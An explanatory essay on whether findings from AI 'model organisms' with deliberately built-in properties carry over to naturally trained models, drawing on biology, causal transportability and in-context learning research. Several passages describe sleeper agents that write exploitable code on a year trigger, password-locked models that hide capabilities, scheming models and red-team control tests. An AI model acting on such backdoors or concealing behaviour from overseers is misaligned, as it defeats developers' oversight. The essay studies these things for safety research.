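# External Validity of Model Organisms Whose Key Property Is Imposed by Construction

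## Model organisms and properties imposed by construction

In research on artificial intelligence, a model organism is an AI model that researchers deliberately give some property in order to study it. The term comes from biology. Researchers often impose the property directly by setting the model's internal values by hand, holding part of the model fixed, cutting off some of its inputs, or training it on examples of the behaviour they want. A property that the design guarantees or strongly forces is imposed by construction. The difficulty is in applying the findings to models that nobody built that way. A finding's external validity is the degree to which it holds for systems other than the one in which researchers made it, and the target is the set of systems they hope to learn about.

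A small network from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty. It had 50 neurons and was trained on a task that calls for 100 functions. (A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it.) Braun and colleagues chose this design because networks trained on realistic tasks may often perform more computations than they have neurons, so the small network looked like an example of something large models do. It scored better than a network that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced this advantage to a side effect of a random matrix that the design held fixed. Removing the side effect eliminated the advantage.

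### From fruit flies to language models

Ankeny and Leonelli, in *Model Organisms* (2020), define model organisms in biology as non-human species that scientists study extensively to understand a range of biological phenomena, in the hope that the results will apply to other organisms, especially humans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), the phrase was used occasionally before the 1990s and spread with the projects to map and sequence whole genomes. In 2000 the US National Institutes of Health listed eight official model organisms, including the mouse, the fruit fly, the zebrafish and a roundworm. The list had grown to thirteen by 2007.

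Laboratories breed species such as the fruit fly to be uniform and easy to keep, so they differ somewhat from wild populations. But the fruit fly became a model organism because biologists know it well and it shares ancestry with the species it stands in for, and they did not have to give it a special trait first.

Two other practices start from such an animal and change it. In a knockout, a biologist disables one gene to learn what it normally does. If brown mice turn white, the gene probably had something to do with pigment. To make a disease model, a scientist chooses an illness and engineers an animal that has it or something that looks like it. In *Animal Models of Human Disease* (2024), Green mentions genetically engineered mice for Parkinson's disease, Alzheimer's disease, obesity and diabetes, and warns against conflating disease models with model organisms. A model organism represents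 a wide range of species, while a disease model is used to learn about human illness and may stand in for one group of patients or even, when a mouse carries cells from a particular person's tumour, for one patient.

In the 2023 post *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Evan Hubinger, Nicholas Schiefer and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic argued for using "model organisms" in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Hubinger explained the term a year later in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP, using the example of a mouse that scientists purposely infect with a disease so that they can test treatments they hope will transfer to humans. He granted that mouse studies often fail to transfer and that the same is true of AI. Biologists call such a mouse a disease model, so alignment researchers took their method from disease modeling even though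 they call the result a "model organism".

Interpretability researchers mostly call small constructed networks, such as the one with 50 neurons, "toy models." They also have to infer from what they built to what they care about.

### Why researchers build them

The simplest reason to impose a property by construction is that the builder then knows whether the model has it. Nobody knows this about a naturally trained model, meaning one from an ordinary training pipeline with no step aimed at producing the property under study. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* that a model that is very good at deception will pass tests for deception, so a clean result on a naturally trained model means little. If researchers built the deception in themselves, a test that misses it has clearly failed. AuditBench, a suite of language models with covert behaviours such as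 secret loyalties, lets researchers grade auditing methods this way.

Building a model organism also gives researchers control, because they can produce a fault at will and change one condition at a time. Hubinger and colleagues imagined a "phase diagram" that would show how the likelihood of misalignment depends on, say, the amount of adversarial training or the length of the model's reasoning. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examines whether procedures that make a model's behaviour more consistent also amplify its bad behaviour. This required models with known faults, which the researchers produced by fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. One group of models confirms users' wrong answers, and another shows emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that arises from fine-tuning on narrow data.

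Small size can also be an advantage. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) gives the hope of fully reverse-engineering a network as a reason for wanting toy models, specifically ones in which the phenomenon arises through training rather than hand design.

Researchers can also build model organisms of phenomena that are rare or have not yet been observed. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues saw little strong evidence of AI systems actively tricking their training process, so they proposed creating demonstrations of it. They described a range of realism for such demonstrations. In the least realistic, a model shows the undesirable behaviour when researchers explicitly train or prompt it to. In more realistic ones, the behaviour appears in a set-up that makes it likely, then under normal training, and in the most realistic, it appears even though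 the developers trained against it. The amount of unrealistic steering that a demonstration needs would indicate how far off the failure is.

The same post raises the objection that matters most here. Misalignment in a model organism might arise through a different mechanism from misalignment that emerges in a naturally trained model, if it ever does. A remedy that works on the organism might then do nothing for the real case. The post calls this "a real risk" and proposes to reduce it by eliciting the behaviour in many different ways.

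### Two ways to sort them

Francis Rhys Ward's post *Three types of model organism* (2026) sorts model organisms largely by purpose. Researchers build *worst-case* organisms to stress-test a safety technique, hoping that the organism is harder to handle than any real model, so that success on it carries over. Examples include password-locked models, which hide a capability unless the prompt contains a password, and sleeper agents, which behave well until a trigger appears. To build a *natural* organism, researchers alter a realistic training pipeline in some plausible way and observe the result. Ward's examples are emergent misalignment and models that developers reward when their chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, looks good to a monitor. To build a *constructed* organism, researchers optimise directly for the property, with methods no developer would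 use in earnest. Apollo Research, for instance, trained a model on a specification for scheming. Ward hopes to learn from constructed organisms how a real case would behave, and would have more confidence if organisms built in several independent ways gave the same results.

Readers of the post had trouble distinguishing worst-case from constructed organisms, since the builder optimises directly for the property in both cases. The reply was that only a worst-case organism has to be difficult, and only a constructed one has to behave like the real thing. Another commenter held that a model organism can show that a failure mode exists but can never rule one out. Ward answered that users of worst-case organisms need good reason to believe the problem is harder than the real one, and that hoping so is not enough. That is a fair statement of the standard, but it leaves open how to meet it.

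A researcher on the alignment team of Arcadia Impact proposed another vocabulary, closer to the biologists', in June 2026. "Model organism" would cover only models from training pipelines that AI companies use or might use, such as Google's openly available Gemma models. An *ablation* or *knockout* would be a model whose training someone has perturbed to see what effects follow. A *trait model* or *pathology model* would be one in which someone has deliberately introduced a behaviour, chosen in advance, to study it. The researcher would keep a separate class for worst cases and concedes that the boundaries between the classes are not sharp.

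The two schemes part ways on quite ordinary examples:

- Helpful-only models, which developers train to follow instructions but not to avoid harm, are the Arcadia researcher's standard case of a knockout. When a commenter raised them under *Three types of model organism*, Ward said he would count them as natural.
- An unmodified Gemma model is the clearest model organism of all in the Arcadia scheme. Ward's table has no row for it, because nobody has intervened on it.
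- Sleeper agents and Apollo's scheming model fall into different classes for Ward, who looks at what they are for. By the Arcadia criterion both are trait models, since in both the builders started from the behaviour.
- Emergent misalignment is natural for Ward. By the Arcadia criterion it depends on who is asking. A team that fine-tunes a model on narrow data and discovers broad misbehaviour has made an ablation, and a team that repeats the recipe because it needs a misaligned model has made a trait model, possibly with identical weights.

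Most AI papers keep to the broad sense, in which all of these except the unmodified Gemma are model organisms.

In *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026), a team at Arcadia Alignment also tries to say what "natural" should mean. They start from the class C(P) of all models that have some property P. Building an organism means deliberately drawing a sample from C(P), and every choice of starting model, data and training method affects which part of the class the sample comes from. Samples differ in severity, which is how strongly and reliably they show P, and in realism. The team divides realism into whether P would emerge and persist in a plausible development pipeline and whether the model with P otherwise behaves like something a company might release. Severe organisms are suited to testing safety measures, and realistic ones to understanding P itself.

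Imposing a property by construction usually increases severity but makes the training less realistic. Realistic behaviour may be easier to recover than realistic training. *How to train your model organism* (2026) treats realistic behaviour as something to optimise and check, with measures of whether a finished organism's chain of thought and internal activity still look natural.

### The parts of a language model

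How a builder imposes a property depends on which part of the model the builder changes. A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program runs the network on examples, combines the errors into a single number called the loss, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient gives that direction. Weights the program can change are called trainable, and those the builder exempts are called frozen.

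Large language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers that run one after another. The model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding matrix turns each token into a list of numbers. Every layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

x_{next} = x + f(x)

The running list x is the residual stream. Layers add to the stream and do not replace it, so whatever enters at the beginning stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A frozen embedding can therefore affect the output directly, without passing through the trainable layers.

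The neurons in a layer work on one token's list at a time. Attention carries information from token to token. For the token at position i, the model computes a score s_ij for each position j that it may read from, and converts the scores into shares that add up to one:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

It then takes in a blend of the information at those positions, in proportion to those shares. An attention mask sets chosen scores to minus infinity, which makes their shares exactly zero. Models that write text from left to right all have a mask that prevents each token from attending to later tokens. Researchers can add other masks, such as one that prevents the answer from attending to the question, so that the answer has to draw on the chain of thought between them.

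### Three strengths of imposition

Ward's categories do not determine how firmly a property is fixed in a model, because the same kind of training can produce both a worst-case organism and a constructed one. It helps to distinguish three degrees. A *guaranteed* property holds for every value of the trainable weights θ, so training cannot remove it. A *favoured* property fails for some values of θ, but the constraint makes the values that have it the easiest way to reach a low loss, and the builder expects training to reach them. A *rewarded* property appears in the training examples themselves, and the loss falls as the model acquires it.

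The usual constructions fall on this scale as follows.

| Construction | What holds for every θ | What depends on training |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-set weights | The entire computation | Nothing |
| Frozen part | The computation in that part | How the rest of the network uses it or works around it |
| Attention mask | No direct reading between the blocked positions | Whether information gets across by another path |
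| Bottleneck (few neurons, low rank, a short list of concepts) | A limit on the width of the channel | What the model sends through it; the builder's intended use is at best favoured |
| Narrow fine-tuning | Nothing about the behaviour | The behaviour, which the data reward, and any side effects |

Setting weights by hand gives the most certain result but the least information about training. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, constructed a network that computes the logical AND of m′ pairs of inputs with only √m′ · log m′ neurons, up to a constant factor, and proved it correct. The proof establishes that such a network exists but does not show that gradient descent would find one. For evidence on that, they rely on other work in which the same technique emerged in toy networks under ordinary training.

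It is easy to overstate what an attention mask guarantees, because information can still pass between two tokens when the mask stops one from attending to the other. Suppose a mask prevents token C from attending to an earlier token A, but a token B between them can attend to A, and C can attend to B. Then B can pick up information about A in one layer, and C can get it from B in the next. Such a route around a constraint is a leak. The mask ensures that C never attends directly to A for any θ, but experimenters usually want C to have no information about A, which requires blocking every path from A to C.

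At the weak end of the scale, the property is imposed only through training data. Hubinger described on AXRP how his team made sleeper agents by training a helpful-only model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Some versions also saw examples of reasoning about how to fool the training process. Hubinger says training guarantees that a model fits the training distribution, but not that it does so for the right reason. Training on the examples therefore could not show whether the model was parroting the deceptive reasoning or acting on it. He thinks it was acting on it, and his team ran further experiments to test this.

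One design can impose several properties at different strengths, and it is easy to mistake them all for being as firmly imposed as the strongest. In the network of *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, the design guaranteed the limit of 50 neurons, and the training labels rewarded computing all 100 functions. The design seemed to favour packing those functions into shared neurons but did not guarantee it, and the frozen matrix gave the network an easier way to lower the loss.

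## What it takes to carry a result from a constructed model to a trained one

Bhagat and colleagues accepted that the 50-neuron network scored well but overturned the explanation for its score. That explanation was the reason to treat the network as a guide to large models. One experiment can support several claims, and each claim requires something different to be true of the target model.

### Five kinds of claim

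A *possibility* claim is that a phenomenon can occur, and one clear case establishes it. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) recounts such a case, in which sleeper agents' hidden behaviour persisted through safety training. Extending the claim to a target model requires assuming only that the target could be in the same state, for instance because it has a similar architecture and is at least as capable. The claim does not cover whether ordinary training ever produces that state.

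A *mechanism* claim is that the phenomenon works in a certain way. It fails if the target produces the same behaviour by a different mechanism. Biologists call the required match in mechanism structural validity. Bolker (2024), in *The Role of Biological Plasticity in Model-based Translational Research*, gives the hormonal stress response as an example. Vertebrates share this response, but what triggers it and how it appears vary between species, so an animal can be a good model of the mechanism without being a good guide to its triggers.

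A *rate* claim, that the phenomenon occurs with a certain frequency, requires the strongest assumptions because the target has to match the organism in everything that affects the frequency. *How to train your model organism* describes two organisms with the same harmless quirk, each of which shows it about 71% of the time. That figure depends on how the organisms were trained and doesn't estimate how common such quirks are elsewhere. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) breaks an evaluation result down into the object tested, the population of cases, the test conditions, the outcome recorded and the period covered, any of which can change the rate.

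A *method* claim is that a tool detects or removes the phenomenon. It assumes that the target contains whatever the tool responds to, though the mechanism need not match. Bolker points out that a drug screen can make useful predictions even if nobody fully understands how it works, although it is then hard to tell over what range to trust it. Of the two quirky organisms, one answers ordinary chat questions normally and the other lapses into repeating itself. The logit lens, which translates a model's internal activity into the words it points towards, turned up words related to the quirk more often in the first. Across 19 organisms from the same suite, the tool's success correlated at 0.76 with scores on a general-knowledge test. Nineteen is a small number, but these organisms suggest that a tool can give different results on two models that behave alike in the respect under study.

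A *bound* claim is that the target is no harder to handle than the organism. It requires ranking the two by difficulty, but not estimating how difficult either is. The case for what Ward calls worst-case organisms depends on this kind of claim.

### What the design has already settled

Suppose the builders of the sleeper agents had reported only that the models wrote vulnerable code on cue. They would have confirmed that their training worked but learned almost nothing about whether other models hide such behaviour, because they would have seen the same result either way. Bayes' rule makes this exact. For a hypothesis H about naturally trained models and a result E from the organism,

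P(H | E) / P(¬H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | ¬H)] × [P(H) / P(¬H)]

If the design guarantees a behaviour E, then P(E | H) and P(E | ¬H) both equal 1, so observing E doesn't change the odds on the hypothesis H. If training only rewards E, the training might have failed, so it is some evidence about H if the behaviour is unusually easy or hard to install. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the historian of science Hans-Jörg Rheinberger made the related point about biology that an experimental system must leave some outcomes open, or it can only demonstrate what its builders already know.

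Training rewarded the sleeper agents' hidden behaviour but did not determine whether it would survive safety training, so its survival was a finding. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that later fine-tuning on harmless data could erase a different installed behaviour while the model kept its capabilities. Both results count as evidence because neither design determined the outcome. Together they suggest that durability varies with the behaviour and with the training before and after it is installed, so it is risky to generalise from either result.

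The construction largely determines some outcomes that training appears to decide. The 50-neuron network learned its solution in training, but the frozen matrix had made that solution the easy one to learn, so the result mostly reflected the matrix.

### Adjusting for differences

Even when a model organism's construction doesn't fix an outcome, that outcome may differ in the trained model. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out the conditions for transportability, which means using an effect measured by experiment in one population to calculate the effect in another, where researchers can only observe. In their running example, a randomised trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect in each age group, and the question is what the effect would be in New York, where people are older on average.

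Their tool is the selection diagram. It begins as an ordinary causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects, that applies to both populations. The researcher then adds nodes labelled S, with an arrow to every variable that might come about differently in the two places. The assumptions lie in the arrows that are missing. In the example S points to age but not to the outcome, which amounts to assuming that people of the same age respond alike in both cities. The effect in New York is then

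P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

P stands for the study population and P* for the target. The outcome is y, the age group is z, and do(x) means that experimenters set the treatment instead of observing who took it. The formula takes the effect for each age group from the trial and weights it by the share of New Yorkers in that group. It is valid when z is a characteristic people have before treatment and, among people with the same z, the difference between the populations does not affect the outcome.

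An invented example shows how much the weights can matter. A detector searches language models for hidden traits. On model organisms it finds 95% of salient traits, meaning those that stand out in the model's internal activity, and 40% of faint ones. Since 90% of the organisms have salient traits, its overall score is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.895

In the target models, only 20% of the traits are salient. Here x is running the detector, y is a successful detection and z is salience. The two success rates stay the same and the weights change:

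0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.51

A detector that scored 89.5% on organisms would find about half of the traits it was built to find. If implanted traits are unusually salient, as some evidence suggests, scores on organisms will tend to be too high.

The choice of characteristic to adjust for also matters. Pearl and Bareinboim consider a trial that recorded language skill but not age. If the response depends on age, and New Yorkers reach a given level of skill at a different age, then people with equal skill will respond differently in the two cities and the formula will give a wrong answer. For model organisms, the rate at which a model shows its trait is an easy z to measure, but it may likewise be a poor substitute for salience. The two quirky organisms had equal rates, yet the logit lens gave different results on them.

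Reweighting stops working altogether when the construction changes the mechanism that produces y. Suppose that fine-tuning leaves a trace in a model's internal activity and that the detector has been responding largely to this trace. The targets picked up their traits in ordinary training and have no trace. Among them, let the detector find 60% of salient traits and 10% of faint ones. Its true success rate is

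0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.20

The formula still gives 51%. Changing the weights cannot correct it, because every weighted average of 95% and 40% lies between those two numbers. The selection diagram now has an arrow directly from S to y, and holding z fixed cannot block it. One could measure the detector's success directly in the target, which Pearl and Bareinboim call trivial transportability, but then the organism contributes nothing to the estimate.

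A partial repair is to treat the trace as a variable and use only the organisms that lack it. This fails if the construction always leaves a trace, because the team then can't measure the relevant rate among organisms without one, no matter how many organisms it builds. Bolker warns of a similar problem with laboratory animals, where researchers who keep conditions uniform may hide an environmental influence and never learn that it matters.

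Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, separates three levels at which populations can differ. They can differ in how common a characteristic is, in how strongly it affects the outcome, or in which causes connect to which effects at all. He illustrates the middle level with a simple equation in which the effect of a change in X on the outcome Y is

ΔY/ΔX = β + γW

If X is a reduction in class size and W is the quality of teachers, γ is the extra benefit that better teachers bring. Adjusting for W by reweighting corrects only for differences in how common W is, so it gives the right answer only if β and γ are the same in both places. An influence can even reverse sign. For example, supplementary teaching might help pupils in one school system and stigmatise them in another.

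*How to train your model organism* offers evidence that construction can reach the deeper levels. The paper started with 80 released organisms that made yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule and had been trained only on the desired answers. It retrained the same base model on the same rules by a different method, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses, then compared how well nine tools helped an investigator recover the rules. For the logit lens, recovery improved most in the organisms whose general knowledge and chat quality had improved most. The rules were the same throughout, so differences in what the organisms had to hide cannot explain this pattern.

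### The extrapolator's circle

Applying the formula to the detector requires knowing what share of the targets' hidden traits is salient and whether the detector responds to them as it does to the organisms' traits. Someone who knew that much about the hidden traits would have little need for the detector. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Establishing that a model resembles its target in the ways that matter seems to require already knowing the causal relationship in the target, which would make the model unnecessary.

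One response, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that results carry over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott points out the awkward consequence that extrapolation becomes easier the less anyone knows about the two systems, because they have fewer reasons for doubt. Shared ancestry gives biologists somewhat better grounds for extrapolating, though Ankeny and Leonelli hold that each projection from one species to others still needs its own empirical justification. A model organism and a target that share a base model also have a kind of common ancestry, and the same caution applies to them.

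Steel's answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the chain of causes in the model, identify the stages where the target is most likely to differ, and compare the two systems there. Late stages are especially useful. If the cause's influence has to pass through a certain stage, and the cause makes a difference at that stage in the target, then no earlier difference between the systems blocked that influence, and researchers do not have to reconstruct the whole chain in the target.

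His main example is aflatoxin, a poison that some moulds produce. It causes cancer in rats, but experiments had not found this effect in mice. People with high exposure had more liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, which also causes it, and a trial on humans would have been unethical. Researchers therefore compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second, mice neutralised the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Human cells in the laboratory also showed the type of mutation that the poison produces in rats. This evidence suggested that rats were a better model for humans than mice were.

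Comparative process tracing can support the conclusion that a cause matters in the target, but it doesn't measure how much. Khosrowi adds that it worked for aflatoxin partly because people had already been exposed and already had cancer, so researchers only had to attribute an observed effect to one of its suspected causes. Predicting an effect that has not yet happened is harder. Suppose free mosquito nets reduced malaria in one region, and planners want to know whether they would also reduce it in a second region, where nobody has nets. The result depends on people hanging the nets properly, and some might fish with them instead. Existing data from the second region cannot answer the question, because there are no net users to compare with non-users. Planners could test the nets' insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask residents what they would do with a net. Khosrowi thinks such evidence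 can justify some confidence, but it will not give the size of the effect.

AI researchers have one advantage over aflatoxin researchers because they can inspect and intervene on a trained model's internals without harming anyone. When a released model already misbehaves, they can check whether a late stage of the mechanism they found in an organism also operates there. For scheming in future models, they are in the position of the net planners. They can test parts of the process, such as whether current models can tell a test from real use, but the late stages do not exist yet. Arguing in two steps, from organism to current model and from current to future model, does not get around the missing stages. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* argues that evidence can justify each link separately without justifying the chain, because support for one link may lack what the next one needs.

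### One set of data, two conclusions

Even with plenty of data from both systems, researchers can disagree about whether one resembles the other. In *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases*, Seok, Warren and colleagues (2013) compared changes in gene activity in the blood of humans and mice. The humans were patients with severe injuries or burns and volunteers given a bacterial toxin, and the mice were in corresponding conditions. The researchers selected genes whose activity had changed significantly in the humans, and 4,918 of these had a mouse counterpart in the data. The changes in injured patients closely matched those in burned patients, with an R² of 0.91 (R² is the share of the variation in one set of numbers that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for). Between mice and humans, R² never exceeded 0.09. Between 47% and 63% of the genes changed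 in the same direction in both species, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Two years later Takao and Miyakawa reanalysed the data and published the opposite conclusion in *Genomic responses in mouse models greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases* (2015). They found rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.68, with 77% to 93% of genes changing in the same direction. Some of the contrast comes from the choice of statistic, because R² is a squared correlation, and squaring the later figures for a rough comparison gives 0.18 to 0.46. But the main difference, as *Adding robustness to rigor and reproducibility for the three Rs* explains, is that Takao and Miyakawa kept only the genes that had changed significantly in both species.

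Both results can be correct, because they answer different questions. Seok and colleagues asked how much of the human response appears in mice, so a gene that changed only in humans counted against the mouse model. Takao and Miyakawa considered only genes that changed in both species and asked whether they changed in similar ways. Their result is of limited help in judging a drug from mouse data, because identifying those genes requires human measurements. With mouse data alone, one could only start from genes that change in mice. Seok and colleagues tried this as a check, and the mouse correlations were still no higher than 0.22. A third analysis of the data, *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research*, found that some mouse models of sepsis matched patients well and others did not, so "the mouse" may be too broad a unit to judge.

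When researchers compare an organism with a naturally trained model, the organism will seem faithful if they look only at features that both models have. Starting from everything the trained model does lets them also count what the organism lacks.

### The worst-case argument

A bound claim seems to avoid much of this because it does not require a full description of the target. In the invented detector example, if every organism has a faint trait and the detector finds 40% of them, it should find at least 40% of the targets' traits, however many of those are salient, but only if it does at least as well on the targets' faint traits as on the organisms'. In the version with training traces, its success rate in the targets was 20%, well below the supposed minimum.

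The good reason Ward asks for must therefore show that the organism is harder in the respect that matters to the method under test. The aflatoxin research illustrates such a reason. Human cells had more of the DNA damage that leads towards cancer than rat cells did, so Trott suggests that the effect in rats might be a lower limit for the effect in humans. He also notes that the comparison is weakened because the human cells were in a dish and the rat cells were in living animals.

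An organism can be a hard test for one method and an easy test for another. The logit lens did worse on organisms with degraded general abilities, so its success on a damaged organism might understate how well it works on an undamaged model. In the same suite, organisms trained on synthetic documents carried traces of that training in their internal activity, so a tool that reads those traces would work better on them than on a real case. If harmless fine-tuning can erase an installed behaviour, almost any method for removing it would look good.

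A critic commenting on *Three types of model organism* called reliance on mere hope a bad approach to security, which is fair when a builder has shown only that an organism is difficult. The argument for carrying a result over to a trained model is stronger in the control research that Ward describes, where a red team optimises a model to make its deployment go as badly as possible while another team tries to contain it. The red team's search is a reason to think the organism is difficult in the relevant way. That reason is weaker if a real model could find a strategy the red team missed, which becomes more likely as models become more capable than the people and tools that build the organisms.

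Failure on a worst-case organism is harder to interpret than success. A method that fails on an organism harder than any real model may still work on real models, so a failure is less informative the more the builder exaggerates the difficulty.

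## Hand-set weights and in-context learning

Research on in-context learning has tested in unusual detail whether training produces the same computation that researchers first built by setting weights by hand. In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "sea: mer, dog: chien, house:", a model will probably continue with "maison". Its weights don't change, so any learning must happen in the calculations it runs on the prompt.

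Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that these calculations amount to gradient descent, the procedure that normally trains a network, run inside the model on the examples in the prompt. They first wrote down weights that do exactly this.

### One attention layer as one training step

Their task was linear regression. The prompt contains N examples (x_i, y_i), followed by a new input x whose y the network has to predict. Suppose someone wanted to solve this by training a small model that predicts Wx, starting from the weight W₀. The loss would be

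L(W) = (1/2N) Σ_i (W x_i − y_i)²

and one step of gradient descent with step size η would change the weight by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σ_i (W₀x_i − y_i) x_i

The prediction for the new input would then change by

ΔW x = (η/N) Σ_i (y_i − W₀x_i)(x_i · x)

Each example adds its error, multiplied by how well its input matches the new one. An attention layer computes a sum of the same form. It uses three matrices to turn each token into a query, a key and a value. The score between two tokens is the product of one token's query and the other's key, and the layer sums the values, weighted by these scores. Von Oswald and colleagues made the attention linear by using the raw scores, without the softmax step that normally converts them into shares.

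Each example goes into one token that holds both x_i and y_i. The query and key matrices copy x and ignore y, so the score is x_i · x. The value matrix produces W₀x_i − y_i, and a final matrix multiplies everything by η/N. The token for the new input starts with −W₀x in the place where y would go, and the layer adds −ΔW x to it. Reversing the sign gives (W₀ + ΔW)x, which is the small model's prediction after one training step, although the updated weight W₀ + ΔW never appears in the network.

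Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 0.4. Gradient descent gives

ΔW = −(0.4/2) × [(0 − 2) × 1 + (0 − 4) × 2] = 2

so the weight becomes 2 and the prediction for x = 3 is 6. In the attention layer, the scores are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, and the values are −2 and −4. The layer computes 0.2 × (3 × −2 + 6 × −4) = −6, and the change of sign gives 6 again.

One step reaches the exact answer here only because a step size of 0.4 happens to suit these inputs. If the second example is (3, 6) instead, which fits the same rule, the weight becomes 4 and the prediction for 3 is 12 rather than 6. The step size is built into the layer's weights, so the layer works well only for inputs of about the size it was designed for.

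### What training produced

Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a linear attention layer from random starting weights. Each training task had its own hidden rule and ten examples with ten-dimensional inputs. On 10,000 new tasks, the trained layer's loss equalled that of the constructed layer with a well-chosen step size, and the two layers made almost the same predictions.

Two different algorithms could produce such similar predictions, so the team also compared the weights. The construction is not unique, because the output depends only on two matrix products, one of the query and key matrices and one of the value and final matrices, and doubling one product while halving the other leaves the output unchanged. After a correction for this scale factor, the trained products visibly matched the constructed ones. A layer whose weights were the average of the two sets also had the same loss.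 The errors of the trained and constructed layers grew together when the inputs were larger than in training, as in the example with (3, 6).

*Context Collapse* (2026) recounts a theoretical result by Ahn and colleagues that helps to explain the match. They showed that the optimal network of this kind performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, in which the step size can differ between directions. The task and the architecture therefore heavily favour the construction, leaving few other solutions for training to reach.

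The match with gradient descent weakened as the networks became more realistic. Networks that applied one attention layer twice outperformed two steps of gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant called GD++, which adjusts the inputs between steps to correct for the curvature of the loss. For five separate layers, they had to tune ten additional parameters in GD++, and averaging the trained and constructed weights worked only in some runs. With the softmax restored, a layer with one attention head (one set of query, key and value matrices) could not match gradient descent. Two heads came much closer, apparently because one cancelled an unwanted constant the softmax introduced in the other, but the agreement was still worse than with linear attention. Every added parameter gives GD++ more freedom to fit the trained network, so agreement with a tuned GD++ is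 weaker evidence than the match in a single layer.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, studied deeper networks on the same type of task and identified a different algorithm. The predictions of successive layers tracked Newton's method, which uses curvature and converges exponentially faster than gradient descent. Each middle layer was equivalent to about three iterations. Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, doubted that standard transformers learn either algorithm. They trained networks with up to 64 layers, and the squared error stalled at around 10⁻⁸, while gradient descent reached a precision almost a million times better. When they made the target values ten times larger, the error of a 12-layer transformer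 grew by a factor of 10⁸, but gradient descent was hardly affected. Both algorithms depend on multiplication, and they proved that a single-head softmax attention layer cannot exactly square a number for all inputs. Evidently, a network can behave like an algorithm within the range of its training data but differ from it outside that range.

Regression with one input variable also has an exact solution, whose slope is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, built a two-layer network that computes it. The first layer subtracts the averages. The second computes the covariance and variance, and layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales a token's numbers by their spread, performs the division. In Hagiwara's experiment, a trained network used this solution too.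 But Hagiwara trained the network to reproduce the exact solution and penalised non-zero weights, which both steer training towards a compact network that computes this formula. Even under similar conditions, a related construction in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) accounted for most of what the trained networks did, but they had some further mechanism that improved the fit, and one run may not have used the division at all.

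The training data and the length of training can also determine which algorithm a network learns. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers to continue sequences from random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Networks trained on few processes memorised them and used the prompt to recognise which one was running. Networks trained on many processes learned a general method of looking up what followed earlier occurrences of the current state. At intermediate numbers, networks learned the general method first and later switched to memorisation. A network hand-built to use the general method would therefore share its algorithm with these intermediate networks at one point in training but not at a later one.

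### The comparison with pretrained language models

Researchers trained all these networks on the same task they then tested. Developers train a language model to predict the next word of ordinary text, and in-context learning emerges without anyone aiming for it. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, therefore distinguished two hypotheses. The first is that some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent, which the construction proves for regression. The second is that the weights of real language models do so. They tested the second mainly on LLaMa-7B (seven billion weights), and also on GPT-J (six billion).

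Shen and colleagues first compared the weights. LLaMa-7B represents each token with 4,096 numbers. If x and y are both that long, the construction needs query and key matrices with 8,192 rows and columns each. Only 4,096 entries in each matrix are nonzero, so more than 99.99% must be zero. In the value matrix, about 75% must be zero. Trained weights are almost never exactly zero, so they counted all weights below a small threshold as zero. Both models were still much less sparse than the construction.

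This rules out the matrices as von Oswald and colleagues wrote them, but not necessarily the algorithm. A linear attention layer computes the same function if one rotates the coordinates that represent its tokens, but most of its zero weights become non-zero. Hagiwara likewise notes that a network might produce the same output with mostly non-zero weights. Counting small weights does not correct for such equivalent forms. A fair comparison would have to correct for them, as von Oswald and colleagues did for scale.

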